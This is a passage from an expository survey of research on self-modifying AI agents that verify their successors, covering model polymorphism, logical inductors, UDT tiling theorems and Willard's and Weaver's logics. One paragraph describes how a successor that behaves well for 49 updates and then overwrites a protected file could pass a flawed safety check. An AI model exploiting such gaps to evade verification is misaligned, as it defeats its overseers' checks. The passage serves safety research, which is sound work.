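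Installing v uses up one update, so v0 is safe for t + 1 updates if it is safe before the first update and every version it accepts is safe for t more. The designers can check the first condition by examining v0, and LCA (t + 1) guarantees the second, so they can prove LCA (t + 1) → Safe (t + 1) v0. The number of cardinals again equals the number of updates.

Together with the case t = 0, this proves LCA t → Safe t v0 for every t. This is the same requirement that v0 imposes on new versions, so a new version with a general replacement mechanism can meet it by the same argument, and so can its successors. A completed update makes up for the lost cardinal here, just as the passage of time made up for the step lost from κ in parametric polymorphism.

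Take t = 2, and suppose that v0 installs v1, which later installs v2. The designers assume two nested inaccessible cardinals and reason as follows:

1. v0 installed v1 only after checking a proof that LCA t → Safe t v1 holds for every t.
2. With two inaccessible cardinals outside, there is a model of inner HOL that contains one, so LCA 1 holds in it.
3. By the proof about v1, Safe 1 v1 is true in that model, and therefore also outside it.
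4. v1 and whatever it installs are safe for one update, so v0 is safe for two.

The proof about v1 can use the same reasoning with one cardinal fewer. It assumes LCA 1 and obtains a model in which only LCA 0 holds. v1 installs v2 only with a proof that LCA t → Safe t v2 holds for every t, so Safe 0 v2 is true in this model. Proving Safe 0 v2 requires examining how v2 behaves, since there is no later version to rely on.

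| System | Updates still covered | Nested inaccessible cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2 | 2 |
| v1 | 1 | 1 |
| v2 | 0 | 0 |

If v2 installs another version, assuming two cardinals is no longer enough, but assuming three would be. The proofs would not need to change, because each one holds for every t.

The case t = 0 prevents procrastination, as κ = 0 did in parametric polymorphism, because a system would have to prove that it will press the button before any update.

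### What model polymorphism costs

The systems prove only conditional statements, so their designers have to assume the condition. If they believe in ten nested inaccessible cardinals, they can trust v0 for ten updates. To trust it for any number of updates, they have to assume LCA t for every t.

Fallenstein and Kumar show that this assumption has a model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is a strongly inaccessible cardinal κ such that every closed and unbounded set of ordinals below κ contains an inaccessible cardinal. It follows that there are κ inaccessible cardinals below κ. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a Mahlo cardinal is much more than they need. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, and some studies of type theory use them too.

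The safety guarantee depends on the assumption about the cardinals. If HOL could refute LCA 50, it would prove LCA t → Safe t v for every t from 50 upwards, whatever v does. A version that behaved well for 49 updates and overwrote the file after the fiftieth could then pass the check. Nobody has found such a contradiction in decades of work on these cardinals, and the systems do not prove that one exists, unlike the agents in Herreshoff's chain, which prove that ZF is inconsistent.

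Like parametric polymorphism, model polymorphism gives only limited trust in other reasoners. The post from the 2015 workshop describes an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take action a. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, but it trusts copies only about future decisions, so it has to prove again that a is safe instead of saving time by taking a as well.

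A commenter on the workshop post thought the agent was right to refuse. If "I am about to do a, so a must be safe" were a valid argument, a reliable predictor could make the agent do anything by announcing it in advance. The post's author replied by adding the condition that the copy, or at least the first agent in the chain of imitation, must have decided without imitating anyone. With this condition the example seems a fair criticism of model polymorphism, since some agent has worked out the decision for itself.

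The post gives a similar example about memory, in which an agent finds a theorem in its own notebook without the proof. The agent may have to prove the theorem again, as it might if a reliable machine had erased the proof.

Model polymorphism works better than a chain of theories when an agent must decide whether to keep running. An agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future. Agents in a chain of theories avoid this only by rewriting themselves to use the next theory, whereas an agent that uses model polymorphism can leave its code unchanged. Yudkowsky was not satisfied, since the agent trusts its later self only because that self is later. The agent still wants its successor to differ from itself, but only in the way that time will change it anyway.

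A further limit of this research, which *Embedded Agency* mentions, is that the results apply only to simple decision procedures, such as aiming for an outcome above some threshold. A system that only has to be safe could use such a procedure.

### What existed in 2015, and Milawa

The software that constructs the links and models consists of about 1,800 lines of ML, the programming language of HOL4, and about 1,000 lines of proof script. It can produce a reflection principle for any suitable statement the user supplies. According to MIRI, the most important difficulty that the earlier theory had not revealed came from polymorphism in HOL itself. A constant in HOL can have many types. A list operation, for example, applies to lists of numbers and to lists of truth values, and the model has to interpret correctly every version that occurs in the statement.

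But Fallenstein and Kumar did not verify any self-replacing system. The operating system is an illustration, and Safe stands for any predicate of the right form. An outside reviewer also noted that they had formalised proofs in HOL but had apparently not implemented a proof checker there, which a self-updating system would need.

The theorem prover Milawa could already replace its own proof checker. It accepts a new checker if the old one verifies a proof that every sentence provable with the new checker is also provable with the old one. Jared Davis and Kumar's colleague Magnus Myreen had verified Milawa down to the machine code that runs it.

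Milawa's test is close to what Wei Dai suggested for the Gödel machine in 2004. Löb's theorem does not prevent Milawa from passing it, because the old checker never has to establish that the new one's theorems are true. The process can therefore continue indefinitely without large cardinals, but no new checker proves more than the first. Yudkowsky objected to Dai that a faster version of a bad system is no improvement. This objection matters little for Milawa, which only has to prove theorems, but an agent needs to know that its successor's actions will be good.

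Fallenstein and Kumar propose a version of HOL that would accept a new checker if it is provably sound, even if it can prove theorems that the old checker cannot. This would require their large-cardinal assumption, since without it Löb's theorem would rule out even an exact copy of the old checker. With the assumption, HOL could accept a checker that adds HOL's consistency as an axiom, which Milawa's test would reject.

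Milawa's approach has a recent counterpart in programming languages. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, presents an interpreter that lets a running program change the interpreter's rules if the change comes with a proof, checked in the Lean theorem prover, that existing programs will still behave as before. In one example, a program makes numbers work as multiplication, so that (2 3 4), which previously had no meaning, evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

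A program can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only with approval from the level above, so no level has to approve changes to its own rules. Amin suggests that language models could propose changes together with the proofs, while people need to trust only the proof checker. Fallenstein and Soares's model divides the work between the suggester and the verifier in the same way. Amin lists the proof theory of iterated reflection, where Löb's theorem causes trouble, among the open questions.

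### The attempt to build an agent

Kumar and Fallenstein next tried to build an agent that used model polymorphism. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI safety, recommended a grant of $36,750, according to its page *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016). The aims were to find out how hard the agent would be to implement and to encourage developers of theorem provers to support self-referential reasoning.

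The agent was to operate in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, build, program and destroy other robots. *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes the task as constructing a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. Safety could mean, for example, that a certain robot survives. The agent would follow the suggester-verifier design of 2014.

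Progress was slow. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, blamed unpolished parts of HOL, which needed further development before the work could continue.

By January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and proved part of its correctness. The library for model polymorphism was still unfinished. One difficulty was that the agent has to run whatever program serves as its suggester, and running new code on demand in a verified way was still a research problem. They instead inserted the suggester's code into the agent's own program.

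The size of the proofs was a larger difficulty. The suggester has to reason about Botworld from inside Botworld, so its proofs need an inner copy of Botworld's rules, the utility function and all the definitions behind model polymorphism. The 2015 software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. A second version partly helped by taking many definitions as axioms instead of rebuilding them. The agent was estimated to need another four person-years of work, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the underlying tools.

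The team did not finish the implementation. Kumar, by then at DeepMind, called proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection a massive undertaking in an interview with Creighton (2019) for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what such a theorem, and a prototype agent, would require. The project showed how hard the implementation would be, but not that model polymorphism works in a running agent.

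The 2017 plan relied on Candle, a theorem prover for HOL that was then incomplete. Its developers later finished it and verified that it accepts only true theorems. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists the formalisation of HOL inside itself by Kumar and colleagues among the work that led to Candle. That line of work began before the collaboration with MIRI, though, so Candle is weak evidence that research on self-trusting agents changed what verification researchers build.

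Kumar also told Creighton that self-referential reasoning might be more satisfactory with logical inductors, a MIRI method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved.

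## 2013 to 2026: replacing proof with probability and expected utility

The logical inductors that Kumar mentioned came out of a line of research that began in 2013, alongside the work on proofs. An agent that cannot prove its own conclusions true might still assign them sensible probabilities. If it also acts on probabilities, it needs only a good enough expectation that its successor is safe, not a proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had tried to extend their model to expected utility, but in the abstract quoted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* they describe the extension as very crude. They lacked a kind of probability that could refer to itself without paradox.

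### A probability that describes itself

Paul Christiano brought an idea for such a probability to a MIRI workshop, where he, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent most of a week refuting one version of it after another. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the surviving version as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. A language that could define its own truth could also express the liar sentence, which is true if and only if it is false. One familiar remedy is to call such sentences neither true nor false. The four researchers objected that this leaves many sentences about self-reference undefined, including harmless ones, and that the language cannot express which ones are undefined, so they gave every sentence a probability instead.

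A probability assignment P is coherent if P(φ) is the chance that the sentence φ holds in a randomly chosen model of a theory T. Every theorem of T then has probability 1, every sentence that T refutes has probability 0, and a sentence that T leaves undecided can have any probability in between.

Now add a symbol Pr to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities. P(φ) is the probability that φ really has, and Pr(φ) is the expression that sentences use for it. Ideally, P would describe itself exactly, so that for all fractions a and b:

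a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

No coherent P can satisfy this condition. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that T proves equivalent to Pr(G) < 1. If P(G) were less than 1, P would assign probability 1 to Pr(G) < 1, and therefore to the equivalent sentence G, so P(G) must be 1. But then P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) < 1, and the other half of the condition implies that P(G) is less than 1, which is a contradiction.

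Christiano and colleagues therefore kept only one half:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1

This is their reflection principle for probabilities. If P assigns φ probability 0.42, it assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) lying between 0.41 and 0.43, and also between 0.4199 and 0.4201, but not necessarily to Pr(φ) being exactly 0.42.

The sentence "you assign me a probability of less than 30 per cent" shows how this avoids a contradiction. Call it W, so that W is equivalent to Pr(W) < 0.3. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a forum post that goes through the paper step by step, works out the general case:

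1. If P(W) were below 0.3, P would be certain that Pr(W) < 0.3. That is W itself, so P(W) would be 1.
2. If P(W) were above 0.3, P would be certain that Pr(W) > 0.3. W would then be false, so P(W) would be 0.
3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

P assigns a probability of 100 per cent to Pr(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any smaller margin around 0.3. It assigns 30 per cent to Pr(W) being below 0.3 and 70 per cent to its being 0.3 or more.

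### The fixed-point theorem

P has to assign the right probability to every sentence at once, including sentences about its probabilities for other sentences. Christiano and colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists.

Each coherent P, however badly it describes itself, has a collection of all the coherent Qs that describe P correctly. Q belongs to the collection if it assigns probability 1 to a < Pr(φ) < b whenever P(φ) lies between a and b. A P that belongs to its own collection describes itself correctly. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a P exists if every collection is nonempty and contains any mixture of two of its members. The theorem also requires that if P₁, P₂, … approach P, and members Q₁, Q₂, … of their collections approach Q, then Q belongs to P's collection.

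The sentence W shows why the theorem has to deal with collections. If P gives W a probability below 0.3, every correct Q gives it 1, and if P gives W a probability above 0.3, every correct Q gives it 0. In both cases, Q and P disagree about W. If P gives W exactly 0.3, however, a correct Q only has to place Pr(W) within every margin around 0.3, so it may give W any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.3.

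The principle needs a margin because of the condition about limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃, … approach a limit P and give W the probabilities 0.31, 0.301, 0.3001 and so on. Each corresponding Q assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(W) is above 0.3, and so does the limit of these Qs. But P gives W a probability of exactly 0.3. A principle that required exact values would exclude the limiting Q, and Kakutani's theorem would no longer apply.

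The proof shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute one. No program could compute P exactly, because it assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes.

### What the margin costs

As a side effect of the margin, a coherent P that obeys the principle gives all its weight to nonstandard models. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* reports Fallenstein's proof of this. Herreshoff's chain of theories had the same side effect.

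The sentence G from the failed exact principle illustrates this. P(G) is 1, so P is certain that Pr(G) is less than 1. By the reflection principle, P is also certain that Pr(G) is greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. In almost every model that P considers, the gap between Pr(G) and 1 is therefore positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n. If T proves that every positive gap is larger than 1/m for some number m, the model must contain such an m, which must be nonstandard.

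P also assigns probability 0 to the statement that Pr is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. Call this statement R, and suppose that R and G both hold. Since G holds, Pr(G) is less than 1. By the reflection principle, the sentence "Pr(G) < 1" then has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so Pr(G) is 1, which is a contradiction. R therefore implies that G is false. But G has probability 1, so R has probability 0. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves a similar result for a weaker version of the principle.

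An agent that used P would thus know each of its own probabilities almost exactly while being certain that it did not know all of them this precisely. PA has a milder form of this problem when it proves every instance of a statement but not the generalisation. This matters when approving successors, because a parent that cannot predict which sentences its successor will consider has to reason about all sentences at once.

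Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* instead gives some sentences only a range of probabilities, much as the approach that Christiano and colleagues rejected gives the liar sentence no truth value. This lets an agent consistently hold a general principle about knowing its own probabilities, provided that the principle is stated using a truth predicate.

### The button again

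In 2014 Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox, in which each version of an agent leaves a task to a later one, also arises in Christiano's logic. Suppose that agents 0, 1, 2, … can each press a button, and let L(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses it. Agent n waits if P(L(n)) is 1, since waiting is then as good as pressing, and otherwise it presses. The reflection principle leads to trouble in a few steps:

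1. Suppose that P(L(n)) is less than 1 for some n.
2. L(n + 1) implies L(n), so P(L(n + 1)) is also less than 1.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain that Pr(L(n + 1)) is less than 1. This is the condition under which agent n + 1 presses.
4. So P is certain that agent n + 1 will press, and P(L(n)) is 1, contrary to the supposition.

P(L(n)) is therefore 1 for every n, so every agent waits. Each is certain that a later agent will press the button, but none ever does. As with Herreshoff's chain, this belief is false but holds in nonstandard models, and P assigns all its probability to such models.

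*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in a simpler device derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below 1, and may otherwise do as it likes. The oracle's only consistent answer is that someone will certainly press it. That answer remains consistent even if nobody does, because each agent's confidence depends only on the next agent.

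Fallenstein suggested allowing only utility functions whose values depend little on sufficiently late actions, a remedy similar to the discounting that protects proof-based agents.

### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over

In this setting, too little trust, the original obstacle, is easier to avoid than too much trust. In April 2013, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025).

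Löb's proof relies on three conditions, P1, P2 and P3, and the obvious ways to read the box as a probability break at least one of them. If □φ means that φ has probability at least 0.99, P2 fails, because φ and φ → ψ can each have probability 0.99 while ψ has probability only 0.98. The proof applies P2 twice, and the losses add up. If □φ means that φ has probability 1, P2 holds but P1 fails in Christiano's logic, where P assigns probability 1 both to the sentence G and to the statement that Pr(G) is less than 1.

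Armstrong did not prove that a probabilistic agent would approve successors like itself. Without Löb's theorem there is no proof that the agent cannot approve them, but it still needs a reason to do so.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Christiano's P is a poor model of an agent that builds a cleverer successor, because it already assigns probability 1 to every theorem and so could learn no mathematics from anyone. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer can run, at least in principle. The algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises those probabilities day by day.

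The probabilities are prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 0.4. A separate program, the deductive process, publishes more and more theorems over time. A trader is a rule that decides each day what to buy and sell at that day's prices, and it exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, defines a logical inductor as a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable, roughly, if its running time on day n grows no faster than some power of n. For any deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

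Suppose a slow program prints only even numbers, and the market charges 50 cents for a share in each sentence "the nth number is even". A trader that buys every such share gains 50 cents each time the deductive process proves one of the sentences. The prices must therefore approach $1, and eventually they get close to $1 long before the sentences are proved. If instead about half the numbers are even, with no pattern an efficient trader can detect, each price stays near 50 cents until the program prints the number.

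To find the prices, the algorithm pools the traders, limits each one's budget, and searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. As in Christiano's proof, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but here a search can find prices that are close enough. The margin also reappears, because traders must respond gradually to small changes in price and so cannot bet on whether a price is just above or just below 30 cents. For a series of sentences like W, each about its own price on a given day, the prices converge to 30 cents.

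### Trusting one's later prices

A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to statements about its own future prices, and the self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues concerns these. Let n be today, let m be some later day, and let I be 1 if the price of φ on day m is above p, and 0 if it is not. Write Eₙ for today's expectation. The theorem is:

Eₙ(φ · I) ≳ p · Eₙ(I)

Here φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. The sentence φ, the threshold p and the later day may all change with n.

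If the inductor learned today that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would give φ a probability of at least p now. Suppose a share in "this program never halts" costs 40 cents today. If the inductor learns that the price will be above 95 cents next month, it should raise the price to at least 95 cents at once, without waiting to learn why. Otherwise, a trader could buy the share now and sell it for more next month.

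Unlike a reasoner in Peano arithmetic, a logical inductor can rely on the probability it will later assign to a sentence φ without seeing the evidence behind it. This is close to the reflective trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed among their requirements in 2013.

In the exact theorem, I rises from 0 to 1 over a narrow range of prices above p instead of jumping. This is necessary because of sentences like W, "the price of this sentence on day m is below 30 cents". Learning that the price will be above 30 cents shows that W is false, but with a sharp threshold the inductor would still have to give W a probability of at least 0.3. With the gradual rise, the prices come so close to 30 cents that I stays near 0.

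The self-trust theorem holds only in the limit, so it gives no assurance about any particular day. A lemma in *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Its prices could therefore be nonsense for the first million days.

The theorem also covers only the later opinions of the same algorithm. It doesn't apply when a parent considers building a machine of a different design or changing how it calculates its prices. And the theorem concerns beliefs, whereas a parent has to approve its successor's actions. An agent could try to get from beliefs to actions by asking for the price of "if I build this successor, all will be well". But if it never builds the successor, the market never receives evidence about whether that price was right.

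### Four assumptions about a maximiser

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post that followed the paper on logical induction, tries to get from beliefs to actions. Each day, the agent in the post picks an action and the program that will act the next day. The post argues that, under four assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing programs that do the same.

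One assumption is that the agent expects as much from "I take an action" as from the particular action it will take. This can fail when an agent must guess heads or tails against a predictor who always foresees the guess and makes it wrong. If the agent considers only what would have happened had it chosen otherwise, it may learn to expect half a win from either heads or tails, but nothing from "I make a guess". Another assumption is that the environment is fair, meaning that an action is worth the same whichever program selects it.

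The agent must also be able to copy other programs. Suppose the environment rewards a complicated dance that the agent only half remembers but another program can perform perfectly. The agent may then have reason to turn itself into that program. But if it can work out the program's next step, it can perform that step itself and remain a maximiser. Finally, the agent's expectation today must agree with what it expects tomorrow's expectation to be, even supposing it takes a particular action.

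Given all this, no other program can be better than a maximiser. Tomorrow's maximiser will know what the other program would have done, and will do the same if that looks best. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's judgement, so it has nothing to gain from switching to the other program.

A commenter objected that the assumption about trust cannot hold for every supposition, because if φ is true but undecidable, a logical inductor never gives it probability 1, even in the limit. The author replied that the argument needs the assumption only for statements settled by the next day, such as which action the agent took, but later became less sure about suppositions in general.

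The post leaves another difficulty unsolved. An agent learns an action's value only by taking it, so its estimates are reliable only if it sometimes tries actions that look inferior. But an agent that does this does not always maximise expected utility, so the argument no longer applies to it. The proof also assumes that several equalities are exact, when for logical inductors they hold only in the limit, and the small errors might undermine trust over a long line of successors.

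### *Understanding Trust*

In the 2013 model, a parent had to establish that its successor's actions would be safe. Demski and colleagues replace this requirement in *Understanding Trust*, where an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. A design tiles if its earlier versions trust its later ones in this sense. The agent only has to compare leaving its successor alone with the available changes, so an agent that expects to do badly can still trust itself if it expects no available change to help.

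Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. An agent that takes the result into account will refuse after heads, because paying then gains it nothing. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays, so its design does not tile. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

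UDT 1.1, one of two versions of the theory, chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues show that it tiles if the world is fair, meaning that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. In a fair world, any policy that includes self-modification is worth the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has fixed all its actions in advance, so it does not have to trust anyone, and the Vingean principle excludes such cases.

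UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the present observation and leaves its responses to other observations for later. This is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is more than two-thirds likely to choose red, red is the better choice, so it may choose red both times and receive $5 instead of $10. An agent with this weakness has a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

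Such traps cannot occur if every action in a better policy also looks better by itself. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 then tiles, but they are dissatisfied with the result because the agent trusts itself only on the bare assumption that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces this assumption with five others that make the agent reason about how it decides.

Suppose that on Monday an agent can rewire itself so that it will take a certain action b on Tuesday. It can also take various ordinary actions, one of which is to pretend to rewire itself. For this case, the assumptions amount to the following:

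- *Limited Self-Modification.* Rewiring changes the agent's response to just one observation, and cannot force it to rewire itself again.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness.* Rewiring itself to do b is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and doing b anyway.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure.* The agent is certain that on Tuesday it will take whichever action UDT 1.0 rates highest, though it may not know which action that is.
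- *Action Coordination.* The agent is certain that Tuesday's highest-rated action is also Tuesday's half of the best pair of actions for the two days.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax.* The "argmax" is the option with the highest expected utility. The agent expects at least as much from doing "whatever belongs to the best pair" on Tuesday as from the best pair itself, with both actions spelled out.

The proof is a chain of comparisons:

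1. Rewiring itself to do b is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself on Monday and doing b on Tuesday, by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That is one pair of actions among many, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than some ordinary action on Monday followed by "whatever belongs to the best pair" on Tuesday.
4. By Action Coordination, "whatever belongs to the best pair" is the same as "whatever UDT 1.0 rates highest on Tuesday".
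5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will do this in any case, so the condition about Tuesday can go.
6. So rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action on Monday.

The agent never works out what it will do on Tuesday, so in that respect the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. The theorem shows only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so it doesn't settle what the agent does when it is indifferent.

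### The assumption that does most of the work

The argument depends mostly on Faith in Joint Argmax, used in line 3. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent must choose between two routes. By its own standards, the north route is worth 0.9 and the south route 0.2. On Monday it has calculated north's value but not south's, so it does not know which route it will choose. It might then value "whatever I rate highest" at only 0.6, and it would do better to hard-code the north route on Monday. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 0.9 from a comparison it has not yet made.

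Demski and colleagues liken this assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and admit it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. The earlier forum post needed a similar assumption, that "I take an action" is worth as much as the action actually taken. An agent that had already made Tuesday's comparison could easily satisfy this, but such an agent could also predict its successor.

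In the 2013 model, the soundness schema was meant to let the parent infer "this action is safe" from "my successor has proved this action safe". Faith in Joint Argmax similarly lets the agent infer "this action is as good as the best" from "this action will come out best". Löb's theorem does not rule out this second inference, but *Understanding Trust* does not derive it from anything more basic. The inference also involves expectations about expectations, so it requires a probability function that can assign probabilities to statements about itself. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's logic, but point out that no real machine could compute it.

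Limited Self-Modification is also restrictive, because an agent that can change only one response at a time cannot replace its whole design, which is what the Gödel machine was meant to do. Demski and colleagues expect that they can relax this assumption considerably, though perhaps not completely, since an agent that learns from experience never sees all the consequences of a permanent change.

### Agents that have not finished calculating

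A better theorem would let the agent be uncertain about the results of its own calculations, as a logical inductor is. But combining logical induction with UDT is difficult, because a UDT agent defers to its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything.

In a variation on the coin example, the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some trial tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these same trials, the agent should estimate the chance h of heads and pay if 100(1 − h) > 10h, which means h is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the trials that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the trials and pay as if the coin were fair. A UDT agent can therefore learn from evidence in the ordinary way when that is to its advantage. Demski and colleagues want an agent that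 learns from its own calculations in the same way, so that it does not have to act on its first guesses.

Combining UDT with logical induction also raises a problem of size. UDT weighs every observation the agent might have made, and for an agent that learns by calculating, an observation is its complete state of belief. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences. A sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of these, so the inductor has not yet assigned it a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra conditions on beliefs about such long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions of this kind will lead to a more realistic theorem. Demski had earlier worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and produced no tiling theorem.

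Demski continued with a project on communication and trust, described in notes (abramdemski, 2025). After hearing a talk on the tiling problem, Scott Garrabrant had suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. This might let the theorems assume less about coordination, since two instances that could exchange messages could agree on the green button. Demski used the language model Claude 4 to help work out the details. The first informal proof was wrong, and Demski discarded several formal drafts.

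## 2013 to 2024: proposals to change the logic or deny the obstacle

An agent that acts on probabilities avoids Löb's theorem because some step of the theorem's proof fails for probabilities. Designers of an agent that still acts on proofs have fewer options. They have to block the theorem inside arithmetic, let the agent act on something weaker than truth, or show that the parent agent never needed the soundness schema.

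### Arithmetic without large numbers

Gödel's second theorem applies to theories that contain enough arithmetic, and the computer scientist Dan Willard studied how much is enough. His *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) describes consistent theories that prove their own consistency. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they cannot prove that multiplication, and in some cases addition, always has a result.

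Willard's theories use subtraction and division, which never yield a number larger than their inputs. Many facts about addition can be restated in these terms. For example, x + y = y + x becomes the statement that if z ≥ x and z − x = y, then z − y = x. The theories do not guarantee that such a z exists for every x and y. A theory of this kind can contain every Π1 theorem of PA, or of a stronger consistent theory, restated in this way.

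This undermines the middle steps of Löb's argument, which rely on conditions P2 and P3. P2 depends on joining two proofs into a longer one. The joined proof's code is roughly the product of the two original codes, so a theory that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product cannot prove in general that the joined proof has a code. The same problem affects P3, which requires an even longer proof.

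Willard then adds an axiom that refers to itself: "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this sentence". By Gödel's theorem, adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, but Willard proves that the weaker theories stay consistent.

Willard's theory cannot be strengthened much. It can prove that no ordinary proof leads to a contradiction only if it omits the axiom that every number has a successor. Solovay showed that Gödel's theorem applies again if this axiom is restored. A theory that keeps addition can rule out contradictions only in proofs that use no intermediate lemmas, and such proofs can be far longer than ordinary ones.

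Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not fit these theories to their agents. An agent needs soundness, but Willard proves that a version of Löb's theorem still stops the theories from proving the soundness schema for all Π1 statements. The theories instead prove that any statement with a proof holds when each "for every number" in it covers only the numbers up to some "tangible" limit, where a number is tangible if somewhat larger numbers exist. They can prove that any particular number is tangible, but not that all numbers are.

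In Willard's theories, a parent also cannot infer that its successor's Π1 theorems are true from the consistency of the successor's theory, as it can in Fallenstein's sound chain. That inference requires the successor's theory to verify a counterexample, and in Willard's theories the verification is a longer proof that may have no code. A parent that wants its successor never to destroy the world could therefore conclude only that the world is safe up to any tangible time. If the parent used the theory that covers ordinary proofs, it could not prove that every moment has a next one, which would make it hard to reason about an endless line of successors.

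Willard instead wanted to explain how people stay motivated to prove theorems when no conventional theory can prove its own consistency. Willard's partial answer is that a thinker can assume that whatever it proves holds for numbers of reasonable size. Willard concedes that the theories are awkward in serious respects.

### Acting on what is assertible

Nik Weaver, whose 2005 puzzle about the rational actor anticipated the obstacle, took part in MIRI's December 2013 workshop and wrote up a proposal the same month. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) keeps all of PA and changes what a machine needs before it acts.

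Suppose a machine reasons in T and may perform some action once it has proved φ. Knowing only that φ is provable (□φ) does not permit the action, even if the proof of φ would be astronomically long. An obvious remedy is to let □φ permit whatever φ permits, but Weaver gives two cases that this does not cover.

In one, the machine needs "φ(n) holds for every n", and has proved only that each φ(n) is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had hoped for a theory that could always take the missing step, which they called coherent quantified belief. Weaver shows that no consistent theory can do this if it contains PA and a machine can list its axioms. Let φ(n) mean that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T. T can prove that every φ(n) is provable:

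1. If n codes no such proof, a calculation shows this, so φ(n) is provable.
2. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n).

A theory that took the missing step would prove its own consistency. One of the four requirements in the 2013 draft therefore cannot be met as stated.

In the other case, which Cameron Freer suggested, the machine has proved "φ or □φ". Either half would license the action, but the machine may be unable to prove either. Deleting every box from a sentence would be too permissive. For example, PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

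Weaver's solution is a new predicate. Write △φ for "φ is assertible", meaning that φ has a perfect justification of some kind, whether or not it is a proof in a particular theory. The main rules are:

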